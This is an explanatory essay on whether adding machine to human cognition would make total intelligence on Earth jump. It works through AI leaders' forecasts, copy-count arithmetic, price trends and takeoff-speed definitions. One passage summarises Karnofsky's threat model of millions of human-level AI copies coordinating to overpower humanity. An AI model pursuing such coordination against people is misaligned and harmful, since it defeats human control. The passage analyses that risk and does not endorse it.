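# Would Adding Machine Cognition to Human Cognition Cause a Sudden Jump in the Total Intelligence on Earth?

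## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

The total intelligence on Earth means the combined cognitive capacity of all humans and machines. It has no agreed definition or unit. Some forecasters and AI executives expect computers to run human-level thought cheaply and at large scale before long. They infer that the total will then rise abruptly, and that most of it will soon be in data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings where companies keep their computers. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what one counts.

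### The two forecasts

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, he said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. By superintelligence he meant a system that would eventually run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. He said that if OpenAI is right about this, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of data centers" than outside them by the end of 2028. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he then called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong". Forbes India's headline, *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*, left out the "if" and the "could" in Altman's prediction.

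Altman returned to the idea in March, at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the investment firm BlackRock. According to TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a summary of the talk, he said that the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level ability in all areas) "has ceased to have much meaning", and he offered the data-centre crossing, "maybe late 2028", as a more useful threshold. The wording of the claim had changed by then. TeamDay and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, both give "cognitive capacity", and elsewhere in the same conversation Altman spoke of "intellectual capability".

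Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, made the other well-known forecast on the Moonshots podcast in January 2026. Fortune quoted him as saying, "I'm confident that by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined." He has given other versions with different dates. In an October 2024 conversation excerpted by New Atlas, he guessed that AI would be able to do what all humans combined can do by 2028 or 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he said it might happen "within five years", as reported in Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026). In July 2026 he again said "around five years", or about 2031. His forecast has therefore moved back by about two or three years in less than two years.

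Neither man gave a unit for his forecast, and neither appears to have supplied one since. In a typical exchange, from The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), the interviewer questioned the five-year timeline, Musk answered that it was his guess, and they moved on to what life would be like. In 2024 he had conceded that AI's improvement was "a difficult thing to quantify exactly", before putting it at tenfold a year.

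Both men have let slip some clues about what they might be counting. Following them takes a little vocabulary.

### Chips, models and tokens

Language models run mostly on GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics. The work consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. One multiplication or addition of numbers that may have a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, and chip speed is measured in these operations per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, is rated at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s when each number is stored in 16 binary digits ("16-bit precision"). Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so a speed rating means little unless the precision is given.

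Companies own many different chips, so analysts total them in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two. The conversion uses rated speeds, and real workloads fall well short of these, partly because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. For example, *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) converts the 4.5 billion words a day that OpenAI reported generating in March 2021 into 6 billion tokens.

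In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman distinguishes between training a model and using it, which is called inference. In training, a huge number of GPUs process a mass of data for weeks or months to produce what is "really just a file of numbers". In inference, the finished model responds to a question. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the one second an adult then needs to solve a physics problem.

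That comparison leaves out copying, which most of the argument about total intelligence depends on. Twenty-two years of education produce one physicist, but a trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied onto any machine with room for it, and every copy can do whatever the original could. After training, the number of copies at work depends only on how many chips and how much electricity the owner can spare for them.

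A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale. For each token it produces, a model performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every number in its file. Training takes about six operations per number for each token of training text. Take a model with 100 billion numbers and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, running at 40% of rated speed, would finish in about nine days.
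- Each token the model writes afterwards needs about 2 × 10^11 operations. The same cluster, at only a tenth of its rated speed, could write 10 million tokens a second.

Ten million tokens a second is about as much text as three million people would produce by talking nonstop. This comparison doesn't measure the quality of the text.

### What the total could be a total of

"Total intelligence" could mean the amount of processing done, the amount of mental work done, or the range of problems that someone or something can solve. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but whether machine cognition would cause a sudden jump depends on which one they use.

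Musk's remarks mostly suggest that he is measuring processing. In the July interview with The Economist he said that for digital intelligence "it comes down to how much AI compute do you have", then discussed chips and electricity. In the January podcast, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said he expected the currency of the future to be "wattage". A few months later the podcast's host asked him whether humans would soon be a "microscopic minority" of the intelligence on the planet. *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Musk agreed, and that he illustrated the scale by saying an AI drawing a million times as much electricity as all of civilisation would still need only about a millionth of the sun's output. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported the July forecast as "AI compute" exceeding the sum of human intelligence, which compares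 chips with minds.

The total processing power of machines is easy to calculate in principle, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed. The total for people depends on the computing power of a brain, and published estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Altman's clue is a comparison of token counts, which he made two months before the keynote in an interview published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025). MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* quotes the passage at length. He was answering a question about OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, so he had a reason to choose a big comparison. He supposed that one AI company generates around 10 trillion tokens a day and that 8 billion people produce 20,000 each. People would then produce 160 trillion tokens a day, and the company about 6% as many.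 He expected a company's models to pass humanity's output, then reach 10 times it, then 100 times.

On these figures the company needs to grow 16-fold. To get there by the end of 2028 it would have to multiply its output by about 2.5 every year. Going from OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a day in March 2021 to Altman's round 10 trillion in December 2025 works out at nearly fivefold a year. If that pace held, the crossing would come in 2027, with more than a year to spare. It may be closer than that. In June 2026, according to The American Bazaar, Altman put the world's average use at about 100,000 AI tokens per person per month, or some 3,300 a day. (That probably includes text that models read as well as text they write, so it isn't a like-for-like update.)

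This is better evidence that a token count is an easy test for machines to pass than that they are about to out-think humanity. Altman more or less said so, calling his human figure "totally wrong" and the exercise "a really silly comparison", useful only for a sense of how the planet's "intellectual crunching" is divided between brains and machines. He also didn't tie it to 2028, so it would be unfair to treat it as the unstated basis of the keynote.

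Tokens also don't measure processing or work very well. As Altman pointed out at BlackRock, they may come from bigger or smaller models, with more or less reasoning, at very different costs. A model can also write a million tokens that nobody wants.

Mental work, or cognitive labour, covers only thinking that produces something people want. One natural unit is the hour of human work that a machine replaces. Parity is the point where machines supply as much of this labour as people do, and it is probably what most listeners took Altman to mean. Processing and mental work can grow at very different rates. Altman told the BlackRock audience that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months, between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. Some of that may reflect cheaper hardware or pricing, but most of a fall that size must come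 from needing less computation. That reduction would not change a count of the world's chips, but it would let the same chips do many times more work on such problems.

Training also means that computing capacity and output of mental work can differ, because it uses a great deal of processing that isn't available for answering questions. Altman expects inference to use a growing share of OpenAI's machines. If it does, the company's output of mental work would rise even in a year when it bought no chips.

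The range of solvable problems is another measure. The Kosovo news site Telegrafi read the keynote this way in *Altman*, saying that AI systems could together think, reason and solve problems on a scale beyond all human experts combined. Musk's 2024 version, about doing what all humans combined can do, is closer to this reading than to his remarks on wattage.

The ranges of problems that people and machines can solve can't simply be added together, because a problem both can solve counts only once. Machines that matched humanity exactly, problem for problem and hour for hour, would double the world's mental work but, at least at first, wouldn't widen the range of problems that can be solved. A single machine that solved one problem beyond any human team would widen that range while adding very little to the total hours of work. More copies of a model that can't find a certain proof may only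 produce more failed attempts at it, though sometimes a large number of attempts is what a problem needs.

### What would count as a jump

A jump can mean that the total suddenly rises far above its past trend. Forecasters call this a discontinuity and measure it by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, happened at once. A jump can also mean that the total starts growing much faster than before, without a sudden break in its level.

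An invented example shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other. The human total stays at 100, while the machine total starts at 1 and triples every year.

| Year | Humans | Machines | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 103 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 109 | 6% |
| 3 | 100 | 27 | 127 | 17% |
| 4 | 100 | 81 | 181 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 243 | 343 | 90% |

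The machines grow at the same rate every year. Growth in the total rises from 2% to 90%, so someone who watched only the total would see almost no change for two years and then something like an explosion. Machines pass humans during the fifth year, with no sudden change at that point.

Now suppose that in year 3 new software makes every existing chip ten times as productive overnight. Machine cognition rises from 27 to 270, and the total nearly triples, from 127 to 370. This is a break in the level, equal to about two years of machine progress at the old rate.

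Altman and Musk both forecast a crossing, and they could both be right about their dates without the level of the total ever breaking from its trend. Altman's premise was "our current trajectory". Musk told the Moonshots hosts to expect "a 10x improvement per year type thing" for the foreseeable future, which is extremely fast but steady.

The faster machine capacity grows, the less the missing unit matters. If two people disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much machine capacity equals one human mind, their dates for the crossing differ by three years at tenfold annual growth, which Musk supposes. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate Altman's token figures would require, the dates differ by about seven and a half years.

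## The argument that the total would jump

The case for a surge combines fast growth with cheap copying. Its proponents seldom set it out step by step, but the versions published since 2005 come down to much the same thing:

1. A computer with about as much processing power as a brain can run human-level cognition, once someone has the right software.
2. Training that software takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained it can run a very large number of copies.
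3. The copies, and the chips to run them on, multiply much faster than people do.
4. Machine cognition and human cognition add up to a single total.
5. So the total grows slowly while machines supply a small part of it, surges around parity, and soon afterwards consists almost entirely of machine cognition.

If the premises about growth and addition hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, as in the earlier table where the machine total tripled every year. The argument can still fail if the right software is never developed, if copies are expensive to run, or if machine and human intelligence can't simply be added together.

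### How many copies the training hardware could run

In the copying step, the number of copies equals the training hardware's speed divided by the speed each copy needs. Suppose a company trains a human-level model with 10^27 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its hardware then averages about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If one running copy needs 10^13 FLOP/s, the same hardware can run about 12 million copies once training ends.

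All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows how much training a human-level model takes, or how much processing a copy would need to think as fast as a person. The number of copies drops to about 120,000 if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and rises to 1.2 billion if each needs 10^11.

The inputs also depend on each other. The rule of thumb given earlier is six operations per number in the model for each training token, and two for each token the model writes. By that rule, 10^27 operations could train a model of 3 trillion numbers on about 55 trillion tokens. A copy writing 10 tokens a second would then need 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which cuts the number of copies to about 2 million. Chips also tend to sit idle more when running a model than when training one. If they ran at a quarter of the training speed, the number of copies would fall to half a million.

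Still, the rule shows why the count tends to be large. Training takes as much computation as writing three times the entire training text, here about 165 trillion tokens, while a copy writing 10 tokens a second around the clock writes only about 86 million in 100 days. Each copy can also work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for an employee, so even half a million copies would work as many hours as 2 million people.

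AI companies plan on something like this. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the resources used to train a powerful model could be repurposed to run millions of instances of it, a number he said matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He expects each instance to take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he allows that slow software and the physical world may limit that speed.

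A recent change in how models are trained works against the copying premise. Developers now get many new abilities from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, accepts that this works in large part by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A model that writes a great deal of reasoning before each useful answer is expensive to run, so the hardware that trained it supports fewer effective workers. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. That seems right for abilities a year or two old, but when a model first reaches human level, the copies could be much more expensive than the simple division suggests.

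### Kurzweil's total for humanity

The best-known early version of the argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he set 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", by which he meant a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. He wrote that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

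AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic from his book of that name. AI Impacts is a research project on the long-run course of AI. The calculation goes as follows:

- One brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second. All living people together therefore manage around 10^26.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new computers then supply at least 10^26, as much as all of humanity.
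- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. The same yearly spending now buys 10^35, or a billion humanities.

On these figures machines reach parity in the early 2030s, more than a decade before the Singularity. Kurzweil didn't count parity itself as the Singularity because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why one humanity's worth of new computing each year would leave the world much as before, if a billion humanities' worth must transform it. It also pointed out that Kurzweil compared a year's production of computers with the whole stock of human brains, though it thought a year's production and the total stock of computers would probably differ little if hardware lasts only a few years.

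The growth rate is another weakness. Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technology doubles about every year, or grows a billionfold in thirty years. But going from 10^17 to 10^26 between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s is a billionfold increase in perhaps 12 to 15 years, which requires doubling every five or six months. He believed that progress itself speeds up, which may explain the difference.

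His hardware forecast has run late. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing, 10^16 calculations a second, by 2020. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At such prices, $1,000 worth of an H100 supplies less than 10^14 FLOP/s, under a hundredth of what he predicted. But if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold shortfall amounts to a delay of only about seven years.

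Kurzweil supported premise 3 by arguing that machine intelligence doubles every year "whereas our biological intelligence is essentially fixed in capacity," a reason later authors have mostly kept. He also said that hardware was not enough. He expected scientists to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. The language models that arrived learned from text instead. The publisher's description of a later Kurzweil book still gives the date as 2045, but it says people will connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold", so it no longer compares a machine total with a human one.

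### From one system to a population

Kurzweil's machines accumulate over decades. The version that makes a sudden jump most plausible starts instead from a single successful program.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) sets out this idea in two forms, one of them called "deployment scaling". Developing the first human-level system takes enormous effort, but making more takes very little, so a huge number could exist soon after the first. That would look like a discontinuity in "something like global intelligence", and in the part of it outside human brains.

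The other form of the argument, "train vs. test", adds a reason why the hardware would already exist. Developers use computation to search for a good design, to train systems built to that design, and to run the trained systems. Searching probably takes much more computation than training, and training much more than running. By the time anyone can carry out a search big enough to succeed, there must be enough hardware for a great deal of training, and hence for a vast number of running copies. AI Impacts described both arguments in order to reject them, arguing that the new copies would mostly replace software only slightly worse.

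Holden Karnofsky put numbers on the idea in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI systems with merely human abilities could overpower humanity if they coordinated against it, so it mattered how many of them there would be.

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that a transformative AI system would need. He supposed that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train, and needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. So whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age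 population.

Karnofsky's figure is about 27 times the 12 million worked out above. He assumes a thousand times as much training compute and ten times as much compute to run each copy, and he has the copies run for a year instead of 100 days. His compute per copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training run is about ten times larger than she expects anyone to be able to afford in 2036. He chose these inputs to fit an early arrival and noted that her central figures would give even more copies.

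Several hundred million copies would still be far fewer than the number of humans. Karnofsky expected the copies to reach a population of billions by earning money to buy or rent more hardware and by researching ways to run more copies on the same machines. Both seem plausible, but they would take time. Someone has to manufacture the extra chips or take existing ones away from other work. A developer that had spent its whole budget on rented machines would also need to raise money before it could run many copies, though it probably could with a human-level system to show investors.

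### Research effort growing 25-fold a year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed recent version. The argument concerns how fast the machine contribution is growing when it catches up with the human one, and it doesn't require a human-level system to appear on a particular day.

This argument covers only research. Its unit, "AI research effort", is the research-relevant thinking that all the AI systems running at a given time contribute, measured as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to contribute the same. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

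This unit measures mental work instead of processing, but it is much harder to observe, since finding the number means working out what a hypothetical crowd of researchers would have achieved. So MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate its growth instead, from two trends:

- The computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year. They base this mainly on the stock of Nvidia chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.
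- The efficiency of inference grows about 10-fold a year, so that a given amount of computing power runs ten times as many copies of a model at a fixed level of ability.

Multiplying the two gives 25. If AI companies put all these gains into running more copies of equally able models, the AI population would grow 25-fold a year. The supply of human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as AI effort growing about 600 times faster than human effort. That figure compares growth rates, 2,400% a year against 4%, not amounts of research. The effect on the total is clearest around parity. Suppose AI research effort is at 4% of the human level, after a year in which total effort grew by about 8%. Over the next year, AI roughly reaches parity and the total almost doubles. In the year after that, the total grows nearly 13-fold, and AI effort ends up about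 23 times the human effort.

They give a similar illustration with headcounts, starting from 100,000 AI researchers at the level of a human expert. If that number grows 25-fold a year, it passes the world's 10 million or so human researchers in about a year and a half and all 8 billion people about two years later.

They think 25-fold is probably too low an estimate of current growth. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by teaching them to use tools. Anthropic has informally estimated this gain at a further threefold a year, which would raise 25 to 75. Companies can also use their gains to make models smarter instead of running more of them. This may be more valuable, because in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

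However, they don't expect current trends to continue unchanged. They estimate that training runs can grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop the growth. Given these limits, they project that AI research effort will grow about 12-fold a year on average over the coming decade. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research themselves, which they call a software feedback loop, they project an average of 50-fold a year. They put the odds of such a loop at roughly even.

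For the decade after parity they offer a conservative case and an aggressive one:

| Average growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for inference | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10^7 times larger | 10^14 times larger |
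| Human researchers | 1.04x | 1.04x |

In the conservative case, AI reaches parity only after power constraints have stopped training runs from growing, and there is no feedback loop. In the aggressive case, parity comes early and the feedback loop operates. The aggressive case's 25-fold average growth rate only matches the paper's estimate of present growth, because faster software progress makes up for slower growth in training runs. The ambitious assumption is that this rate can be sustained for ten years.

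MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity in research is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They put the growth in research effort into a model of technological progress with diminishing returns, and conclude that a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their argument depends on treating twice as many AI researchers as twice as much research effort, which they call reasonable while conceding that there is room for disagreement. This is also the step that relies most on adding machine cognition to human cognition.

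### What the falling price measures

Most of the 25-fold growth comes from the tenfold gain in efficiency, and MacAskill and Moorhouse derived that mainly from prices. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By early 2025, a customer could get a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from a model that cost about $0.04 per million tokens. That is a 500-fold fall in a little over two years, which they rounded to tenfold a year. (Over the 27 months or so that had actually passed, it works out closer to 15-fold.)

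Newer figures point to a slightly faster fall in price than theirs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the 13-fold trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that it goes back to 2021. Using a 13-fold annual fall instead of a 10-fold one raises the estimated growth in AI population from 25-fold to about 33-fold a year.

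The rate of decline varies widely around the average. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7 to 10-fold a year for games and 16 to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled a large dataset of the cost of running such tests for *The Price of Progress* and found a fall of 5 to 10-fold a year.

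Prices can also fall without any change in the amount of computation each copy needs. If a company halves its prices by accepting a smaller profit, each chip still runs as many copies as before. Roodman and Bye suggest that something like this may explain the steep early price falls, because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. This matters for the surge because a model that had only just reached human level would be in that early phase, when price is the poorest guide to efficiency.

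Another problem is that multiplying the fall in the price of a test score by the growth in computing power counts hardware improvements twice, because part of that fall comes from cheaper computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year. Dividing Epoch AI's 13 by 1.35 gives about 9.6, which brings the product back to 24, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure.

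They had a second reason for the tenfold figure. Effective training computation, which combines bigger runs with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year, and they reckoned that doubling it very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a fixed ability. But a footnote in the paper points to a less favourable ratio for language models, in which shrinking a model enough to halve its running cost takes about four times the effective training computation. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective training computation cuts the running cost by a factor of only about 3.2.

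These differences matter less than one might expect. The table shows how long AI research effort would take to grow from 1% to 100% of the human level, with each efficiency figure multiplied by 2.5 to account for growth in computing power.

| Source of the efficiency figure | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in AI effort per year | Years from 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footnote's ratio of training to running | 3.2x | 8x | 2.3 |
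| Price falls two years after a score is first reached | 4.7x | 12x | 1.9 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10x | 25x | 1.4 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13x | 33x | 1.3 |
| Price falls when a score is first reached | 75x | 190x | 0.9 |

The slowest and fastest rows differ by less than a year and a half. The 2.5-fold growth in computing power looks sound too, since Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It also estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, using an index that also accounts for chips' memory and the links between them. Some of that extra gain has presumably shown up in lower prices already, so multiplying 4.6 by 13 would overstate the total. The claim that machine capacity multiplies much faster than people is the best supported of all the premises.

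Growth in machine capacity doesn't show what work machines can do. A falling price for a fixed test score means that the same money buys more and more answers to that kind of question. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats a warning from the Epoch AI report that developers may tune their models to well-known tests, so some of the apparent gain may not carry over to other work. Even without tuning, a physics exam tests only part of what a physicist does. If machines can do only some of a researcher's job, growth of 25-fold a year increases only that part, and people still have to do the rest.

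## Whether a smooth rise in machine capacity can produce a jump

Suppose for now that human and machine cognition simply add, although in practice much work needs both at once. Call the human part H and the machine part M. If H grows at a steady rate h and M at a steady rate m, then in any short time the first gains hH and the second gains mM. The growth rate of the total is therefore

(hH + mM) / (H + M) = (1 − s)h + sm

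where s is the machine share of the total. This is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by share. While machines supply almost nothing, the total grows at about the human rate. Once they supply almost everything, it grows at about the machine rate, and it never grows faster than that. (Here h and m compound continuously, so 4% a year means h = ln 1.04, about 0.04, and 25-fold growth means m = ln 25, about 3.2.)

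### How long the changeover takes

When machines supply 10% of the total, the ratio of machine to human effort is 1 to 9. At 90% it is 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The ratio grows at the rate m − h, so going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/(m − h) years. The table below assumes that human effort grows 4% a year and uses three annual growth rates for machine effort: 2.5-fold (the growth in computing power alone), 5-fold (MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case) and 25-fold (their estimate for AI research effort today).

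| Machine growth per year | Years from 10% to 90% of the total | Growth of the total in the year after parity | Years the same gain takes at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 5.0 | 1.8x | 15 |
| 5x | 2.8 | 3.0x | 28 |
| 25x | 1.4 | 13x | 65 |

In the fastest case, the total grows at a rate of about 43% a year when machines supply a tenth of it. Less than a year and a half later, machines supply nine tenths, and the total grows at a rate of about 18-fold a year. Neither the total nor its growth rate changes suddenly at any point. A graph with weeks along the bottom would show only a bend, sharpest around the time machines and humans contribute equally, though anyone living through the change would probably call it a jump.

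### Years ahead of what?

The practice of measuring jumps in years of past progress comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020), which applied it to each new record in a technology. Suppose a technology's score on some metric was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If the score is now 800, a hundred years' worth of progress has happened in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation classed discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It classed a discontinuity as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

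By this measure, the year after parity at 25-fold growth contains a discontinuity of 64 years, because the total grows as much in that one year as it would in 65 years at 4%. That figure applies only if the observer expected the total to keep growing at 4%, but the total had already doubled in the year before parity. An observer who expected it to keep doubling every year would find the next year's 13-fold rise only 2.7 years ahead of schedule. An observer who had projected the human and machine parts separately would find it exactly on schedule.

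Whether the rise looks like a jump also depends on how often someone measures the total. In the first month after parity, the total grows by about 16%, which is less than four years' growth at the old rate of 4% a year. A true break would be just as large in monthly figures as in yearly ones.

The size of a jump in a real technology can also depend on the trend it is measured against. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), the write-up of the AI Impacts study, reports that the nineteenth-century steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that reflects the warships' accelerating growth.

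Forecasting human and machine capacity separately seems better than projecting their total directly, because the growth of machine capacity is visible long before it makes up most of the total. People who follow only broad totals, such as national output, could still be surprised.

### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI's effect on the world would build up gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to make than the system itself, so somebody will make it first, and it will already transform a great deal. He called this a slow takeoff. AI Impacts quotes his definition, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had instead sorted takeoffs by how long they last, with a fast one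 taking minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Total output can grow smoothly and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy in which the AI part grows faster than the rest but remains too small to notice until late. A commenter who writes as the test's author replied that if AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so total output roughly doubled and the takeoff only just counts as slow.

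With human effort growing 4% a year, the dividing line works out at about 3.3-fold annual growth in the machine part:

- At 2.5-fold growth, the total more than triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow.
- At 5-fold growth, it rises by only about 54% in those four years, so the takeoff is fast.
- At 25-fold growth, it rises by about 22%. The first one-year doubling begins when machines supply only about 4% as much as people.

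At 25-fold growth, the same smooth curve is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's timescale, a fast one by Christiano's test, and not a discontinuity if human and machine capacity are projected separately. Much of the disagreement over whether there will be a "jump" could therefore remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. The commenter had raised their estimate from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but put nearly all of it on cases close to the dividing line, with less than 10% on a sudden leap. The test also concerns world output, which needs factories and materials as well as thought, and the commenter expected the physical requirements to slow things down.

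A smooth rise can still leave little time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but skiing down would still be dangerous. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. That is close to the 2.8 years in the table for 5-fold growth, though he was measuring something different.

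### Why copying alone does not start a jump

AI Impacts disputes the copying argument, which holds that total intelligence should jump on the day the first human-level system is ready. It replied that nearly all products, especially software, are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so if that were enough to cause jumps, they would be everywhere. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of computers can have it within days, but they were already running one that was slightly worse, so the improvement across all of them is small.

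The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose the world's chips run 100 million copies of a model that does 80% as much useful work as a person, and a new model that does 100% replaces it overnight. The machine total rises from the equivalent of 80 million workers to 100 million. If machine capacity is growing 25-fold a year, an increase of that size would take about 25 days anyway. If the old model had been nearly useless, though, the same replacement would add the equivalent of almost 100 million workers overnight. Copying multiplies the gap between the new system and the old one, so it can make a discontinuity much larger, but it doesn't create the gap.

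The reply leaves out the training chips, which can run copies of the model once training ends. A developer that had split its hardware evenly between training and running models could double its output of machine work that day. At 25-fold annual growth, output would double in under three months anyway, and the extra output lasts only until the next training run begins.

AI Impacts also accepted that human-level software would have produced a discontinuity if it had appeared in 2018, because it would have been so much better than any software in use then. The reply therefore depends on how good the previous system is. By 2026, AI agents were already doing a good deal of paid work, so the systems that human-level software would replace are much better than they were when AI Impacts wrote.

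### What could start one

A hardware overhang is one way a smooth rise in machine capacity might produce a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses the term for the case where the first human-level system arrives when there is already far more hardware than it needs. Its owners could then duplicate it cheaply, run it much faster, or scale it up in some other way.

The earlier example, in which new software made every chip ten times as productive overnight, was a small overhang. If the gain were 1,000-fold, and machines had been supplying 1% as much cognitive labour as people, the total would rise 11-fold overnight. That rise equals about 60 years of growth at 4% a year, though the 1,000-fold gain equals only about two years of machine progress at 25-fold growth a year.

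An overhang requires the software to arrive after the hardware. If developers are waiting for more chips, they are already using all the chips they have, and each new data centre will make their systems only somewhat better. 2026 looks more like this second case. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year, which suggests that few chips are idle. But busy chips can still be running inefficient software, so high prices don't rule out an overhang. The yearly tenfold gain in efficiency can be seen as an overhang that developers use up as fast as they find it. A jump would require several years of such gains to arrive together.

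#### A missing insight

Software could improve that suddenly if it lacked a single idea and someone found it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this "missing gears" and gives the example of whole brain emulation, copying a brain's workings into a computer. A project that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of a working mind's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in the debate, expects a discontinuity of roughly this kind.

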